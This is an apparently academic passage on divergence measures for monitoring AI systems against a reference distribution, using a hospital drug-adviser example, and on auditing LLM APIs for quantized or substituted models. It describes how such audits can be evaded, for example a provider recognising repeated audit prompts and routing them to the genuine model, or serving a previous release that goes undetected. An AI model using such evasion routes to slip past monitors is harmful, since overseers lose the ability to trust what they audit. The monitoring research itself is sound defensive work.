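Choosing a smoothing value therefore involves judging how bad a violation is, even though it looks like a technical setting. Smoothing also gives each forbidden combination a small tolerated rate. In a large network with many forbidden combinations, these rates can add up to a substantial share of all cases, even at one in a million each. A clearer method is to count violations of strict rules separately and calculate the divergence over the permitted cases alone. Modellers who smooth the reference should report the value they used and check whether the ranking stays the same with a different one.

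### Separating the system's behavior from its input

S3 is further from N than the other two advisers on every measure, except where smoothing makes S2 the furthest. With the original N, S3 has a KL(S‖N) of .222 bits, a total variation distance of .20 and a chi-squared divergence of .44. S3 prescribes as the reference does, so all of this difference comes from its larger share of allergic patients.

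Relative entropy makes it possible to separate a difference in patients from a difference in prescribing. The probability of a case is the probability of its input multiplied by the probability of the output given that input. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and averaging each part gives the chain rule:

KL( S(i, o) ‖ N(i, o) ) = KL( S(i) ‖ N(i) ) + Σ S(i) × KL( S(o | i) ‖ N(o | i) )

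Here i is the input and o is the output. The term on the left is the joint divergence. The first term on the right is the divergence between the two input distributions, and the second is the conditional divergence, which averages the difference in behavior over the inputs the system receives.

| Adviser | Input | Behavior given input | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | .0345 | .0345 |
| S2 | 0 | .0665 | .0665 |
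| S3 | .2217 | 0 | .2217 |

In machine learning, a change in the inputs is called covariate shift and a change in the relation between input and output is called concept shift. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) uses a version of the chain rule to express the total shift as the sum of the two.

The same reasoning applies to two Bayesian networks with the same arrows. The divergence between them is the sum, over all variables, of the divergence between the two networks' probabilities for each variable given its parents. A variable whose table has not changed contributes 0, so Budhathoki and colleagues use the terms to find which part of a process has changed. In a larger hospital network, the terms could show whether an adviser had changed its choice of drug, its choice of dose or both. *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2023) points out that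 changes in the environment can inflate the joint divergence without limit. Its measure sums only the terms for variables that the environment has not altered. In the hospital example, it would leave out the term for the allergy record.

The other measures have no such exact sum, and total variation can stay the same when behavior changes if the inputs have changed too. Suppose S2 moves to a hospital where 30% of patients are allergic and still gives drug A to 21% of allergic patients. Its total variation distance from N is .20, the same as that of S3, which gives A to only 1% of them. Both advisers put .20 too little probability on patients without the allergy and .20 too much on patients with it, and total variation does not depend on how that surplus is divided between the two drugs. The joint relative entropy does differ, at .421 bits for S2 in this hospital and .222 bits for S3.

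Comparing only the outputs does not isolate the behavior either. *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) proves that a change in a cause's distribution alone also shifts the distribution of its effect, by at most the same relative entropy. A pharmacy that tracked only how often each drug was prescribed would find drug B in 53% of S3's prescriptions instead of the expected 40%, a divergence of .051 bits. For S2 with its original patients, the divergence would be .0012 bits, because twenty extra prescriptions of A per thousand hardly change the totals. The pharmacy would therefore investigate S3, even though it follows the reference, and overlook the danger S2 poses to patients.

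### Joint or conditional divergence

The conditional form is right when a monitor must judge the system's own behavior and the system does not influence its inputs. For example, a prescription adviser does not choose its patients, so the hospital should not penalize it for their allergies.

Conditional divergence still depends partly on the inputs, because their distribution provides the weights for the average. S2 has a divergence of .665 bits for each allergic patient and 0 for everyone else. With 10% allergic patients the average is .0665, and with 30% it is .20, although the adviser treats each kind of patient the same way in both cases. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that the need to choose some distribution for the weights is hard or impossible to avoid. A monitor can keep the weights fixed by always using the input distribution of N. S2 then scores .0665 in both hospitals, and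 any change over time must come from the adviser.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on a new task and measured how much of their earlier ability they lost. They averaged the divergence between the original and trained models' outputs over inputs from the new task, in the direction that corresponds to KL(N‖S) with the original model as N. A curve based on this average explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a small network that classified images of digits and clothing, and 71% for language models. The researchers attribute the weaker fit for language models partly to noisy estimates.

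*Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the idea with other models and tasks and found a weaker relationship. The correlation between divergence and lost performance was .52, and among models trained by imitating examples, larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Conditional divergence thus seems useful for detecting that a model's behavior has changed, but it is only a rough indicator of lost performance.

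The joint form is appropriate when the combination of inputs and outputs matters in itself, as it does for a hospital that has to treat the allergic reactions. A large input term is also a sign that the system is working with a population nobody has tested it on. Reporting the two terms of the chain rule separately serves both purposes and keeps a harmless change in the inputs from hiding a dangerous change in the advice.

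The joint form is also necessary when a system influences its own later inputs. Laidlaw and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated insulin controller. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly smaller doses. At any glucose level, the dose is close to what the base controller would give. But each dose affects the next glucose reading, and the small reductions eventually take patients far outside the healthy range.

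A KL penalty on the doses alone left the true reward at −73,400, slightly worse than the base controller's −72,600. A KL penalty on the joint distribution of glucose levels and doses improved it to −48,900. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two penalties are equivalent because the model does not influence the prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models over whole conversations or with tools, where each output helps determine the next input.

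## Worst-case measures and what they guarantee about rare events

Average measures can stay small despite a rare violation, because a case that is rare under both distributions adds almost nothing to the total. Suppose only one patient in 100,000 is allergic to drug A, instead of one in ten. N still gives A to 1% of allergic patients, while an adviser, like S2, gives it to 21%. This adviser's KL(S‖N) is .0000067 bits, about 5,000 times smaller than the harmless S1's. Even its chi-squared divergence is only .00004, compared with .05 for S1. A monitor with a threshold high enough to pass S1 would also pass this adviser, although the adviser is as dangerous to each allergic patient as S2.

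Worst-case measures don't use the weights. They depend only on the most extreme ratios of S(x) to N(x), however rarely those ratios occur.

### Max-divergence

Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio:

D∞(S‖N) = log₂ max [ S(x) / N(x) ]

S1's largest ratio is 4/3, for drug B and no allergy, so its max-divergence is 0.42. For S3 the largest ratio is 3, which gives 1.58, and for S2 it is 21, which gives 4.39. The adviser with one allergic patient in 100,000 also has a max-divergence of 4.39. KL(S‖N) is an average of the logarithms of all the ratios, so it can never exceed the max-divergence, which is the largest of those logarithms.

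An event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its cases, so if no case is more than r times as probable under S as under N, no event is either. S1's max-divergence therefore guarantees that no event is more than a third more probable under S1 than under the reference.

This guarantee does not extend to conditional probabilities. Suppose 11 in 10,000 patients at a hospital are allergic, and the adviser there gives drug A to 10 of those 11 but otherwise prescribes as N does. Violations are as frequent as under N, at .001, and no other combination is more than 1.11 times as probable as under N, so the max-divergence is 0.15. By this measure the adviser is closer to the reference than S1, yet the adviser gives nearly every allergic patient the wrong drug. Max-divergence misses this because it registers only increases in probability, and the biggest change here is a fall in the probability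 of treating an allergic patient correctly.

### The Chan–Darwiche distance

The Chan–Darwiche distance also takes the smallest ratio into account:

D(S, N) = log₂ max [ S(x) / N(x) ] − log₂ min [ S(x) / N(x) ]

It is 0.68 for S1, 4.72 for S2, 1.95 for S3, and 10.1 for the adviser that treats 10 of 11 allergic patients wrongly.

Chan and Darwiche proposed this measure in *A distance measure for bounding probabilistic belief change* (conference paper 2002, journal version 2005) to find out how far a Bayesian network's conclusions can move when someone edits its probabilities. The formula is older. *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) identifies it with the DeRobertis distance from Bayesian statistics, and Cohen and Fausti study it as a metric introduced by Hilbert in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023).

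The distance D is a metric. It is symmetric because swapping S and N inverts every ratio S(x)/N(x), which leaves the difference between the logarithms of the largest and smallest ratios unchanged. It is 0 only if all the ratios are equal, and they must then all be 1 because both distributions add up to 1. For the triangle inequality, let T be a third distribution. Each ratio S(x)/N(x) is the product of S(x)/T(x) and T(x)/N(x), so the largest S(x)/N(x) is at most the largest S(x)/T(x) times the largest T(x)/N(x). Similarly, the smallest S(x)/N(x) is at least the smallest S(x)/T(x) times the smallest T(x)/N(x). Taking logarithms and subtracting gives D(S, N) ≤ D(S, T) + D(T, N).

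Unlike total variation, the Chan–Darwiche distance is not an f-divergence, as Leonelli, Görgen and Smith (2015), in *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond*, point out.

### A limit on every change in the odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Chan and Darwiche's main result is that moving from N to S multiplies or divides the odds of any event α, given any other event β, by at most 2^D.

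The proof uses only the largest and smallest ratios. The odds of α given β are P(α and β) divided by P(β and not α). Moving from N to S multiplies the numerator by at most the largest ratio and the denominator by at least the smallest, so the odds rise by a factor of at most the largest ratio divided by the smallest, which is 2^D. Swapping α with its negation gives the limit on how far the odds can fall.

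No tighter limit is possible, because the two extreme cases always reach it. For S2, these cases are the two treatments of an allergic patient. The odds of drug A for such a patient rise 26-fold, from .001/.099 under N to .021/.079 under S2, which matches the limit of 2^4.72, or about 26. For S1, the limit is a 1.6-fold change, and the odds of drug B for a patient without the allergy rise by that factor, from .5 to .8.

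In terms of probabilities, if N gives α a probability of q given β, then S gives it at most

2^D q / (2^D q + 1 − q)

A conditional probability of 1% can therefore rise to at most 1.6% under S1 and 21% under S2.

Relative entropy offers no such limit, as the rare allergy example shows. S2's total KL(S‖N) is .665 bits multiplied by the share of allergic patients. As that share shrinks, the total approaches 0, but the odds of the wrong drug for an allergic patient remain 26 times too high. A relative entropy above 0, however small, therefore can't rule out a 26-fold change in some conditional odds. The same is true of KL(N‖S), total variation and chi-squared, which are also proportional to the share of allergic patients here.

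Chan and Darwiche had good reason to work with odds, because the relative change in a number's odds limits how much editing it can affect the rest of a network, while the absolute and relative changes in the number itself do not. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011, first published in 2002) shows that an infinitesimal change to one number can move a conclusion's probability by .5. In one example, changing the probability that someone has tampered with a fire alarm from .02 to .036 moved another probability by .15. According to *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2014), another version of the paper, this change can alter the odds of anything else in the network by a factor of at most 1.85.

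### Computing the distance from a network's tables

If S and N are Bayesian networks that differ in a single row of one table, the distance between the networks equals the distance between the two versions of that row, so a program can compute it from that row alone. Relative entropy is harder to compute because it also depends on how often the row applies. Leonelli and colleagues show that the same is true of all f-divergences.

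*Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche 2012, first published in 2004) extends the method to changes in several rows. For a yes-or-no variable, it uses the largest change in log odds in any row as the distance. This can be too low, because the largest and smallest ratios of new to old probability may lie in different rows. Suppose an adviser treats allergic patients as S2 does and also halves the use of drug A for other patients, from .60 to .30. The odds of A change by a factor of 26 in one row and 4 in the other, so the formula gives 26. But among patients who receive A, the odds of an allergy rise from .001/.60 to .021/.30, a factor of 42. This equals the true limit, which is the largest ratio (21) divided by the smallest (0.5).

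The error does not overturn the paper's practical advice. In a network about fires, Chan and Darwiche wanted to lower the probability of tampering, given smoke and people leaving the building, from 2.87% to 2.5%. Changing one number in the alarm's table could have changed other odds by a factor of up to 2.70. They report a factor of 1.56 for small changes spread over the whole table. The correct factor could be as high as 1.56 squared, or 2.43, but spreading the change still disturbs the network less.

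When the networks differ in two tables that share no variables, the distance between the networks is the sum of the distances for the two tables. In general, the distance is hard to compute. Kwisthout and van der Gaag state, without giving the proof, that deciding whether the Chan–Darwiche distance is below a given value is NP-complete and that the same question for relative entropy is PP-complete. Complexity theorists think PP-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

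A monitor can also use the distance to separate a change in patients from a change in prescribing. Jeffrey's rule updates a distribution when the probabilities of some events change, and leaves all probabilities conditional on those events as they were. Zhou, Wang and Qin, in *Belief-Kinematics Jeffrey’s Rules in the Theory of Evidence*, cite Chan and Darwiche's result that, of all distributions with the new probabilities, the rule produces the one closest to the original in Chan–Darwiche distance. Raising the share of allergic patients in N to 30% by this rule gives exactly S3, which has a distance of 1.95. Any adviser with that share of allergic patients must therefore have a distance of at least 1.95. S2 would have a distance of 6.34 in the same hospital, so a change in its patients cannot be the whole explanation.

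Comparing only the two drug tables ignores how common each type of patient is, so the distance stays at 0 for S3 and 4.72 for S2 whether 10% or 30% of patients are allergic. Unlike conditional relative entropy, a worst case over patients needs no weights.

### How probable a violation can be

A hospital may know only the value of one f-divergence and want to know how frequent violations could be. Let p be the probability of the violation under N, here .001, and q its unknown probability under S. Merging all the permitted cases into one leaves two cases, with probabilities p and 1 − p under N, and q and 1 − q under S. Merging cannot increase an f-divergence, so its value for these two cases is at most the known value. The largest q that satisfies this condition is a guaranteed upper bound on the violation's probability under S.

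For total variation, the condition is simply q ≤ p + TV. For chi-squared, the two terms add up to (q − p)² / [p(1 − p)], which gives

q ≤ p + √[ χ² × p(1 − p) ]

For KL(S‖N), the condition is

q log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) log₂[ (1 − q) / (1 − p) ] ≤ KL

A program can solve this for q by trial and error. Max-divergence guarantees that q ≤ 2^D∞ × p, and the Chan–Darwiche distance limits the odds of the violation.

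| Known measure | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | .101 | .021 | .201 |
| KL(N‖S) | .027 | .023 | .115 |
| KL(S‖N) | .014 | .0216 | .051 |
| χ²(S‖N) | .0081 | .0211 | .022 |
| Chan–Darwiche distance | .0016 | .026 | .0038 |
| Max-divergence | .0013 | .021 | .003 |
| True probability | .001 | .021 | .003 |

Nearly every measure is almost accurate for S2. S2 differs from N only in how it treats allergic patients, so it is nearly correct to assume that the whole difference consists of violations. Worst-case measures have no advantage here, and the Chan–Darwiche distance does slightly worse than the others.

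These measures are much more useful for showing that a harmless system is harmless. S1's differences from N all concern patients without the allergy, but an average does not show where differences lie. If we know only that S1's total variation distance is .10, we must allow for up to 101 violations per thousand patients. Knowing KL(S‖N) instead lowers that limit to 14, and chi-squared lowers it to 8. Max-divergence lowers it to little more than the one violation expected under N.

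The gap widens as the violation becomes rarer. Suppose N gives a much more serious error a probability of one in a million, and the measures have the same values as for S1. Among a million patients, total variation would allow about 100,000 such errors, KL(S‖N) about 3,400, chi-squared about 225 and max-divergence 1.3. Of the four, only max-divergence gives a bound that shrinks in proportion to p.

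People who know only the relative entropy often use Pinsker's inequality, which converts it into a limit on total variation. With relative entropy in bits, the inequality is

TV(S, N) ≤ √[ ½ × ln 2 × KL(S‖N) ]

For S1 the limit is .109, close to the true distance of .10. For S2 it is .15, although the true distance is .02. A hospital that relied on this limit would have to allow for about 150 violations per thousand patients, instead of the 21.6 that follow directly from the same relative entropy. Pinsker's inequality is loose here because it has to hold for events of every probability, including those near one half, where a small relative entropy permits the largest shift. Inequalities of this kind, which Gibbs and Su collected, are convenient for converting one measure into another, but for a rare event with a known p, solving the condition for q gives a much tighter limit.

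### When one ratio decides everything

A measure that depends on the most extreme ratio can be determined by a single unimportant combination. Suppose N gives a seldom-used brand of drug B a probability of .0001, and an adviser prescribes it to 1% of patients. The protocol allows this, but the ratio is 100 and the max-divergence is 6.64, well above that of S2. The result also depends on a number that the modellers may have guessed. If they had entered .0002, the max-divergence would have been one unit lower.

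If the hospital sets the violation's probability to 0 in N, both worst-case measures are infinite for all three advisers, as is KL(S‖N). The Chan–Darwiche distance is also infinite when a system never does something that N allows. For example, the harmless adviser that gives drug B to everyone has a max-divergence of 1.58, the same as S3, but an infinite Chan–Darwiche distance. For such cases, Cohen and Fausti prefer a version of this distance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It equals (√R − 1)/(√R + 1), where R = 2^D, which gives .12 for S1 and .67 for S2. But every infinite distance becomes 1, so S1 and S2 still get the same score when N rules out the violation.

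For continuous quantities such as doses, the measures can be infinite even if neither probability density is ever 0. For example, two bell curves with the same width and slightly different centers have a small total variation distance, but the ratio between their densities grows without limit in the tails.

The largest ratio is also the hardest quantity to estimate from data, because it often belongs to a case that rarely occurs. An adviser that followed N exactly would produce no violations in 37% of logs of 1,000 patients, and the Chan–Darwiche distance calculated from those logs would be infinite. In another 8% of logs it would produce three or more violations, and its estimated max-divergence would be at least as high as S3's.

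A hospital can avoid much of this by comparing only the events it cares about. If it compares S and N on the violation alone, the log ratio is 0 for S1, 4.39 for S2 and 1.58 for S3, and the rare brand no longer affects the result. If it instead compares the probability of drug A given an allergy, S3 also scores 0. However, the guarantee then covers only the chosen events, so an error that nobody thought to include could become a thousand times more frequent without changing the result.

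Coarsening the variables, by merging some of their values, keeps the comparison general. The ratio for a merged combination is a weighted average of the original ratios, so merging can never raise the largest ratio or lower the smallest. If the rare brand replaces other brands of drug B, combining all the brands brings the ratio of 100 back to 1. Sorting doses into a few bands, with everything above some dose in one band, makes the distance between the two bell curves finite. The merging has to be explicit, because Cohen and Fausti show that comparing only the averages of smoothly varying functions leaves this distance unchanged, although the same restriction turns total variation into a more forgiving measure.

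Merging the wrong combinations can hide the violation. If the hospital compares only drug frequencies, as the pharmacy that overlooked S2 did, that adviser's max-divergence falls from 4.39 to 0.05. Modellers should therefore merge only combinations that the protocol treats alike.

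## Measuring divergence when the system can only be sampled

Every distribution-level measure uses S(x), which a monitor does not have if the AI system is a black box. Onnes therefore considered relative entropy and the Chan–Darwiche distance of limited use at run time and preferred to flag individual outputs as they occur. This avoids checking inputs the system may never receive and suits a system that keeps learning while in use.

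A monitor can still estimate a divergence from a log of cases. How many cases it needs depends on the measure, the number of possible outputs and what the monitor already knows about S.

### Exact calculation with both models

Even when both models are available, as when a hospital replaces one Bayesian network with a revised version, some measures are much easier to calculate than others. For two networks with the same arrows, each variable's term in the relative entropy needs only the probabilities of that variable's parents under S. Squared Hellinger distance and chi-squared divergence are sums of products of table entries, which inference programs already compute. A program can find the largest and smallest ratios in the worst-case measures by running the same procedure with maximization or minimization in place of addition. These calculations are all fast as long as the clusters in the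 junction tree are small.

Total variation does not split into such terms, because it contains the absolute value of a difference between two products. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a proof that computing it exactly is #P-complete, even when all the variables in both models are independent. No known algorithm solves #P-complete counting problems quickly.

A rough estimate is much easier. A program can draw cases from S, calculate 1 − N(x)/S(x) for each, count negative results as 0 and take the average. For S2, a violation contributes .95 and every other case contributes 0, so the average approaches .02. About 18,000 draws are enough to keep the error below .01 with 95% confidence, however many variables the network has. That is accurate enough for S1's distance of .10, but it leaves S2's distance uncertain by up to half its value, and it could not distinguish a distance of .0001 from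 0.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found an algorithm whose error is proportional to the distance, so it also works for small distances. It applies to networks with the same arrows and small clusters. Total variation is the sum of S(x) − min[S(x), N(x)] over all cases. For each case, the algorithm replaces the smaller of the two probabilities with the product of the smaller table entries, which can never be larger. This overestimates every term, and ordinary inference can sum the overestimates. The algorithm then draws cases in proportion to their overestimates and calculates the true term as a fraction of the overestimate for each case drawn. The average fraction multiplied by the sum of the overestimates gives the distance.

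### Why counting fails

A monitor with only a log can replace S(x) in the formula with the frequency of x in the log, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. This works well for the hospital's four combinations. If an adviser follows N exactly, the estimate of KL(S‖N) from a log of 1,000 patients is too high by about .002 bits on average, which is small compared with .0345 for S1 and .0665 for S2.

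The plug-in method fails with twenty yes-or-no variables. Suppose all roughly one million combinations are equally probable under both S and N. In a log of 1,000 cases, nearly every case is unique and has a frequency of .001, about a thousand times its true probability. The plug-in estimate of relative entropy is about 10 bits and the estimate of total variation is about .999, although both true values are 0.

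If the monitor also has only a sample from the reference, KL(S‖N) becomes infinite as soon as the system produces an output that the reference sample lacks. For a language model, this happens almost immediately. Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are more than 10^255 possible 50-token replies. Smoothing helps little when nearly every reply is missing from the sample.

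### Measuring similarity between outputs

Two replies that differ in one word are nearly the same, but a method that only counts exact matches treats them as entirely different. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, avoids this by using a kernel, a function that gives a similarity score to any pair of outputs. Its square is

MMD²(S, N) = average similarity of two outputs from S + average similarity of two outputs from N − 2 × average similarity of one output from each

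Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is positive when the outputs within each group resemble each other more than they resemble the other group's outputs. A monitor can estimate the average similarity within each group and between the groups from samples. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) equivalently defines MMD as the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, where the kernel determines which functions are considered.

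The simplest kernel is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions' probabilities, as *AgentProv* (2026) notes for a test that compares which tools AI agents choose. For the hospital's advisers, this gives .02 for S1, .0008 for S2 and .061 for S3, so S1 looks 25 times as far from the reference as the dangerous S2. The hospital can change the kernel to give violations more weight. If the kernel adds 100 to the similarity of any two violations, MMD² rises to .041 for S2 and stays at .02 for S1.

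The Wasserstein distance uses a distance between outputs instead of a similarity. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving probability between outputs, and each move counts as the amount moved times the distance. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. When all different outputs are one unit apart, it equals total variation. If the hospital puts violations ten units from everything else and keeps all other combinations one unit apart, S1 scores .10, S2 .20 and S3 .218. For a single number such as a dose, a program can estimate the distance from two equally long logs by sorting both and averaging the gaps between paired values. Two bell curves that differ only slightly in their centers have an infinite Chan–Darwiche distance, but their Wasserstein distance is just the gap between the centers.

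### Testing whether a model is the one advertised

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on companies that sell access to language models through an API, an interface where customers send requests and get text back. To save money, a provider may quantize the model (store its numbers at lower precision) or substitute a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as testing whether two samples come from the same distribution.

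Their test used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia text. They drew an average of ten replies per prompt from the reference model and ten from the model under test, and calculated MMD with a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. To find out how large a value chance produces, they repeatedly drew two samples from the reference and calculated MMD between them. The test flags a model if its value is in the top 5% of these values. At this sample size, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked versions of five models. The exact-match kernel needed more replies because identical replies are rare.

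The kernel that Gao and colleagues used reflects only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss changes in how the positions depend on each other. An adviser that gave every drug and every dose at the right frequency, but paired them wrongly, would have an MMD of 0.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where providers served their versions of four Llama models. They flagged 11 as different from the models Meta published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), some versions were about as far from Meta's model as a different model would be. On coding tasks, MMD explained only 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed, so a large distance means that a model has changed, but not necessarily that it has become worse.

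A dishonest provider could defeat this design by recognizing the repeated prompts and sending them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, instead sent 100 different, ordinary prompts once each. For each prompt, they generated 100 replies on their own copy of the model, scored these and the provider's reply by how highly that copy ranked their tokens, and recorded where the provider's reply fell among the 100. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely, so the test checks whether the positions depart from a uniform distribution.

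Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over all shares of replaced replies, from none to all. For models quantized to 4 bits, their test averaged .39 for Gemma, .59 for Mistral and .64 for Llama, while MMD averaged .21, .50 and .63. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were easier to detect, at .86 to .90. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. In one comparison, MMD flagged a provider's Mistral model every time, but the provider had merely left out a space at the beginning of each reply. When they restored the space, the detection rate fell to .21.

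A monitor that only has to detect changes can use prompts chosen for their sensitivity to change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) searched for prompts to which a model gives two different first tokens even when its temperature, which controls randomness, is at the minimum. The two tokens are nearly tied at such a prompt, so even a tiny change to the model can make it return the same one every time. The researchers recorded 50 replies to each of five such prompts. Each later check needed only three more replies per prompt, and they averaged the total variation distance over the prompts.

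The researchers deliberately altered nine models, and the test ranked a changed model above an unchanged one with probability .90, compared with .61 for the best other text-only method at the same cost. They then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They confirmed one of these from the provider's public log, which recorded that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. But the total variation on these prompts is a poor measure of change in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the prompts for being unstable. The test often detected a single step of further training, whether or not anyone would have noticed a difference in the replies.

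### Detecting a few substituted replies

S2 differs from N for only 20 patients in a thousand, and averaging over all cases dilutes such a difference. An auditor faces the same problem when a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. There is also no single reference distribution, because honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this situation. The test requires a copy of the advertised model and proceeds as follows.

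1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and collects one reply to each.
2. The auditor's copy calculates how improbable each token in a reply is. A program subtracts the improbability that the copy would expect on average at that point, adds up the differences over the reply, and divides by their standard deviation. A typical reply scores near 0, however long it is.
3. The program repeats the calculation for 151 temperatures and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch come closest to adding up to 0. This absorbs changes that affect all replies, such as an unusual temperature setting.
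4. It counts the replies that still score above 3. If the scores follow a bell curve, chance produces about one such reply in 740.
5. It compares the count with a threshold. To set this, the auditor runs the same procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that each exceeds in at most 5% of audits, and takes the highest.

Low probability alone is a poor sign of conflict, because a reply can be improbable just because it is long or its topic allows many wordings. Step 2 corrects for this by comparing the reply's improbability with that of replies the model would normally produce.

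The researchers tried the test on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, and it flagged each of them in at most 6.9% of audits. They also mixed in real replies from other models. The table gives detection rates when a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies attributed to Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short replies, fixed settings | Longer replies, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | .33 | .69 |
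| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | .42 | .00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | .73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | .83 | .99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model from another company is easy to detect, but the previous release of the same model can go entirely undetected. For the longer replies from the developer's platform, doubling the number of requests did not help, and even with 25% of replies substituted the detection rate was only .07. Adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the short replies once their thresholds also had to allow for all the legitimate configurations. The tests were designed for an easier task, but this one is closer to what an auditor faces. The hospital has a similar problem with acceptable treatments, since a monitor that allows for every legitimate variation needs a higher threshold and misses more.

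In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) also estimate the share of substituted replies. They ask for random digits or strings, because models differ in the outputs they produce for such requests, and count the replies that are atypical of the advertised model. Suppose such replies make up 2% of the genuine model's output, 52% of the substitute's and 17% of the provider's. The substitute's share is then (17 − 2) / (52 − 2), or 30%. For pairs of models that their prompts could separate well enough, they detected a 30% share 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. For substitutes they had studied beforehand, their estimate was within 4 percentage points of the true share. The number of requests required is roughly inversely proportional to the share, so a 3% share would need about ten times as many as a 30% share.

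### Accumulating evidence case by case

These tests fix the number of cases in advance. A monitor that runs a daily test with a 5% false alarm rate will flag an unchanged system about once every 20 days. A sequential test lets the monitor check after every case without accumulating false alarms.

The simplest version extends the likelihood ratio for a single case. The monitor starts at 1 and multiplies by S(x)/N(x) for each new case:

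Wₙ = S(x₁)/N(x₁) × … × S(xₙ)/N(xₙ)

In terms of the earlier bet, the skeptic of N stakes one dollar on the first case and all the proceeds on each later one. If the cases come from N, the average of Wₙ therefore stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that Wₙ ever reaches 1/a is at most a. So a monitor that flags the system when Wₙ reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

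Relative entropy determines how quickly the test detects a difference. On average, each of the system's cases adds KL(S‖N) to the base-2 logarithm of Wₙ, which must rise by 6.64 for Wₙ to reach 100. This takes about 100 patients for S2, at .0665 bits per patient, and about 190 for S1, at .0345 bits. These figures are low because Wₙ usually jumps past the threshold. The true average for S2 is about 125 patients, since each violation multiplies Wₙ by 21.

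A test that flags the harmless S1 within 200 patients is not much use to the hospital, but the monitor can choose which rival to bet on. The table gives the average change in log Wₙ per patient for each combination of adviser and rival.

| Adviser at work | Bet on S1 | Bet on S2 |
|---|---|---|
| N | −.033 | −.028 |
| S1 | .035 | −.028 |
| S2 | −.033 | .067 |
| S3 | −.026 | −.084 |

When the bet is on S2, Wₙ tends to rise only if S2 is at work. The false alarm guarantee also becomes more useful. The bet pays 21 when an allergic patient receives drug A, .80 when an allergic patient receives drug B, and 1 for all other patients. The expected payout is at most 1 for any adviser that gives A to no more than 1% of allergic patients, whatever it does for everyone else. S1 and S3 meet this condition, so the chance of ever flagging either is also at most 1%. This cap, unlike the earlier one, does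 not depend on the probabilities in N that express no rule.

The hospital can bet without knowing that S2 gives A to 21% of allergic patients. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses a general form of bet in which each case multiplies the total by 1 + λ(Z − δ). For the hospital, Z is 1 if an allergic patient receives A and 0 if the patient receives B, δ is the tolerated rate of .01, and λ is the size of the bet. A λ of 20.2 gives the payouts of 21 and .80. A more cautious λ of 5 gives payouts of 5.95 and .95, and the hospital would then need about 140 patients, instead of 100, to detect S2. The monitor may change λ as results come in, provided that each bet depends only on earlier cases.

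Rare inputs slow the test. If only one patient in 100,000 is allergic, an adviser that treats allergic patients as S2 does will see about a million patients before the monitor flags it. But in both hospitals, the test needs only about a dozen allergic patients on average. A hospital that can query its adviser could therefore test it on invented patients with allergies instead of waiting for real ones. Onnes's preference for watching the system in operation makes sense when nobody knows which inputs are dangerous, but here they are known from the protocol.

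A change that comes late is harder to detect. While an adviser follows N, the bet on S2 loses .028 bits per patient on average, so after 1,000 patients the logarithm of Wₙ is about 28 below its starting point. If the adviser then began to behave like S2, the monitor would need about 520 patients to detect the change. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions e-detectors, sequential methods for finding such changes. One kind starts a new bet with every patient and adds up the running totals of all the bets. If the monitor raises a flag when this sum reaches 10,000, false alarms under N are on average at least 10,000 patients apart, and the monitor would detect S2 roughly 200 patients after the change. False alarms will eventually occur, but that is probably acceptable for a system that learns continually.

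### Detecting shifts in behavior

For a language model, nobody can write down S or a simple list of violations. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) reduces each reply to one number, such as its toxicity, and uses a small neural network to place the bets. The original and current models both answer each prompt. The network compares the two toxicity scores and wins money if it has learned from earlier prompts how they tend to differ. If the scores have the same distribution, no network can expect a profit. The auditor can also set a tolerance ε, and the program then divides the total by e^ε after every prompt so that small differences do not produce a profit.

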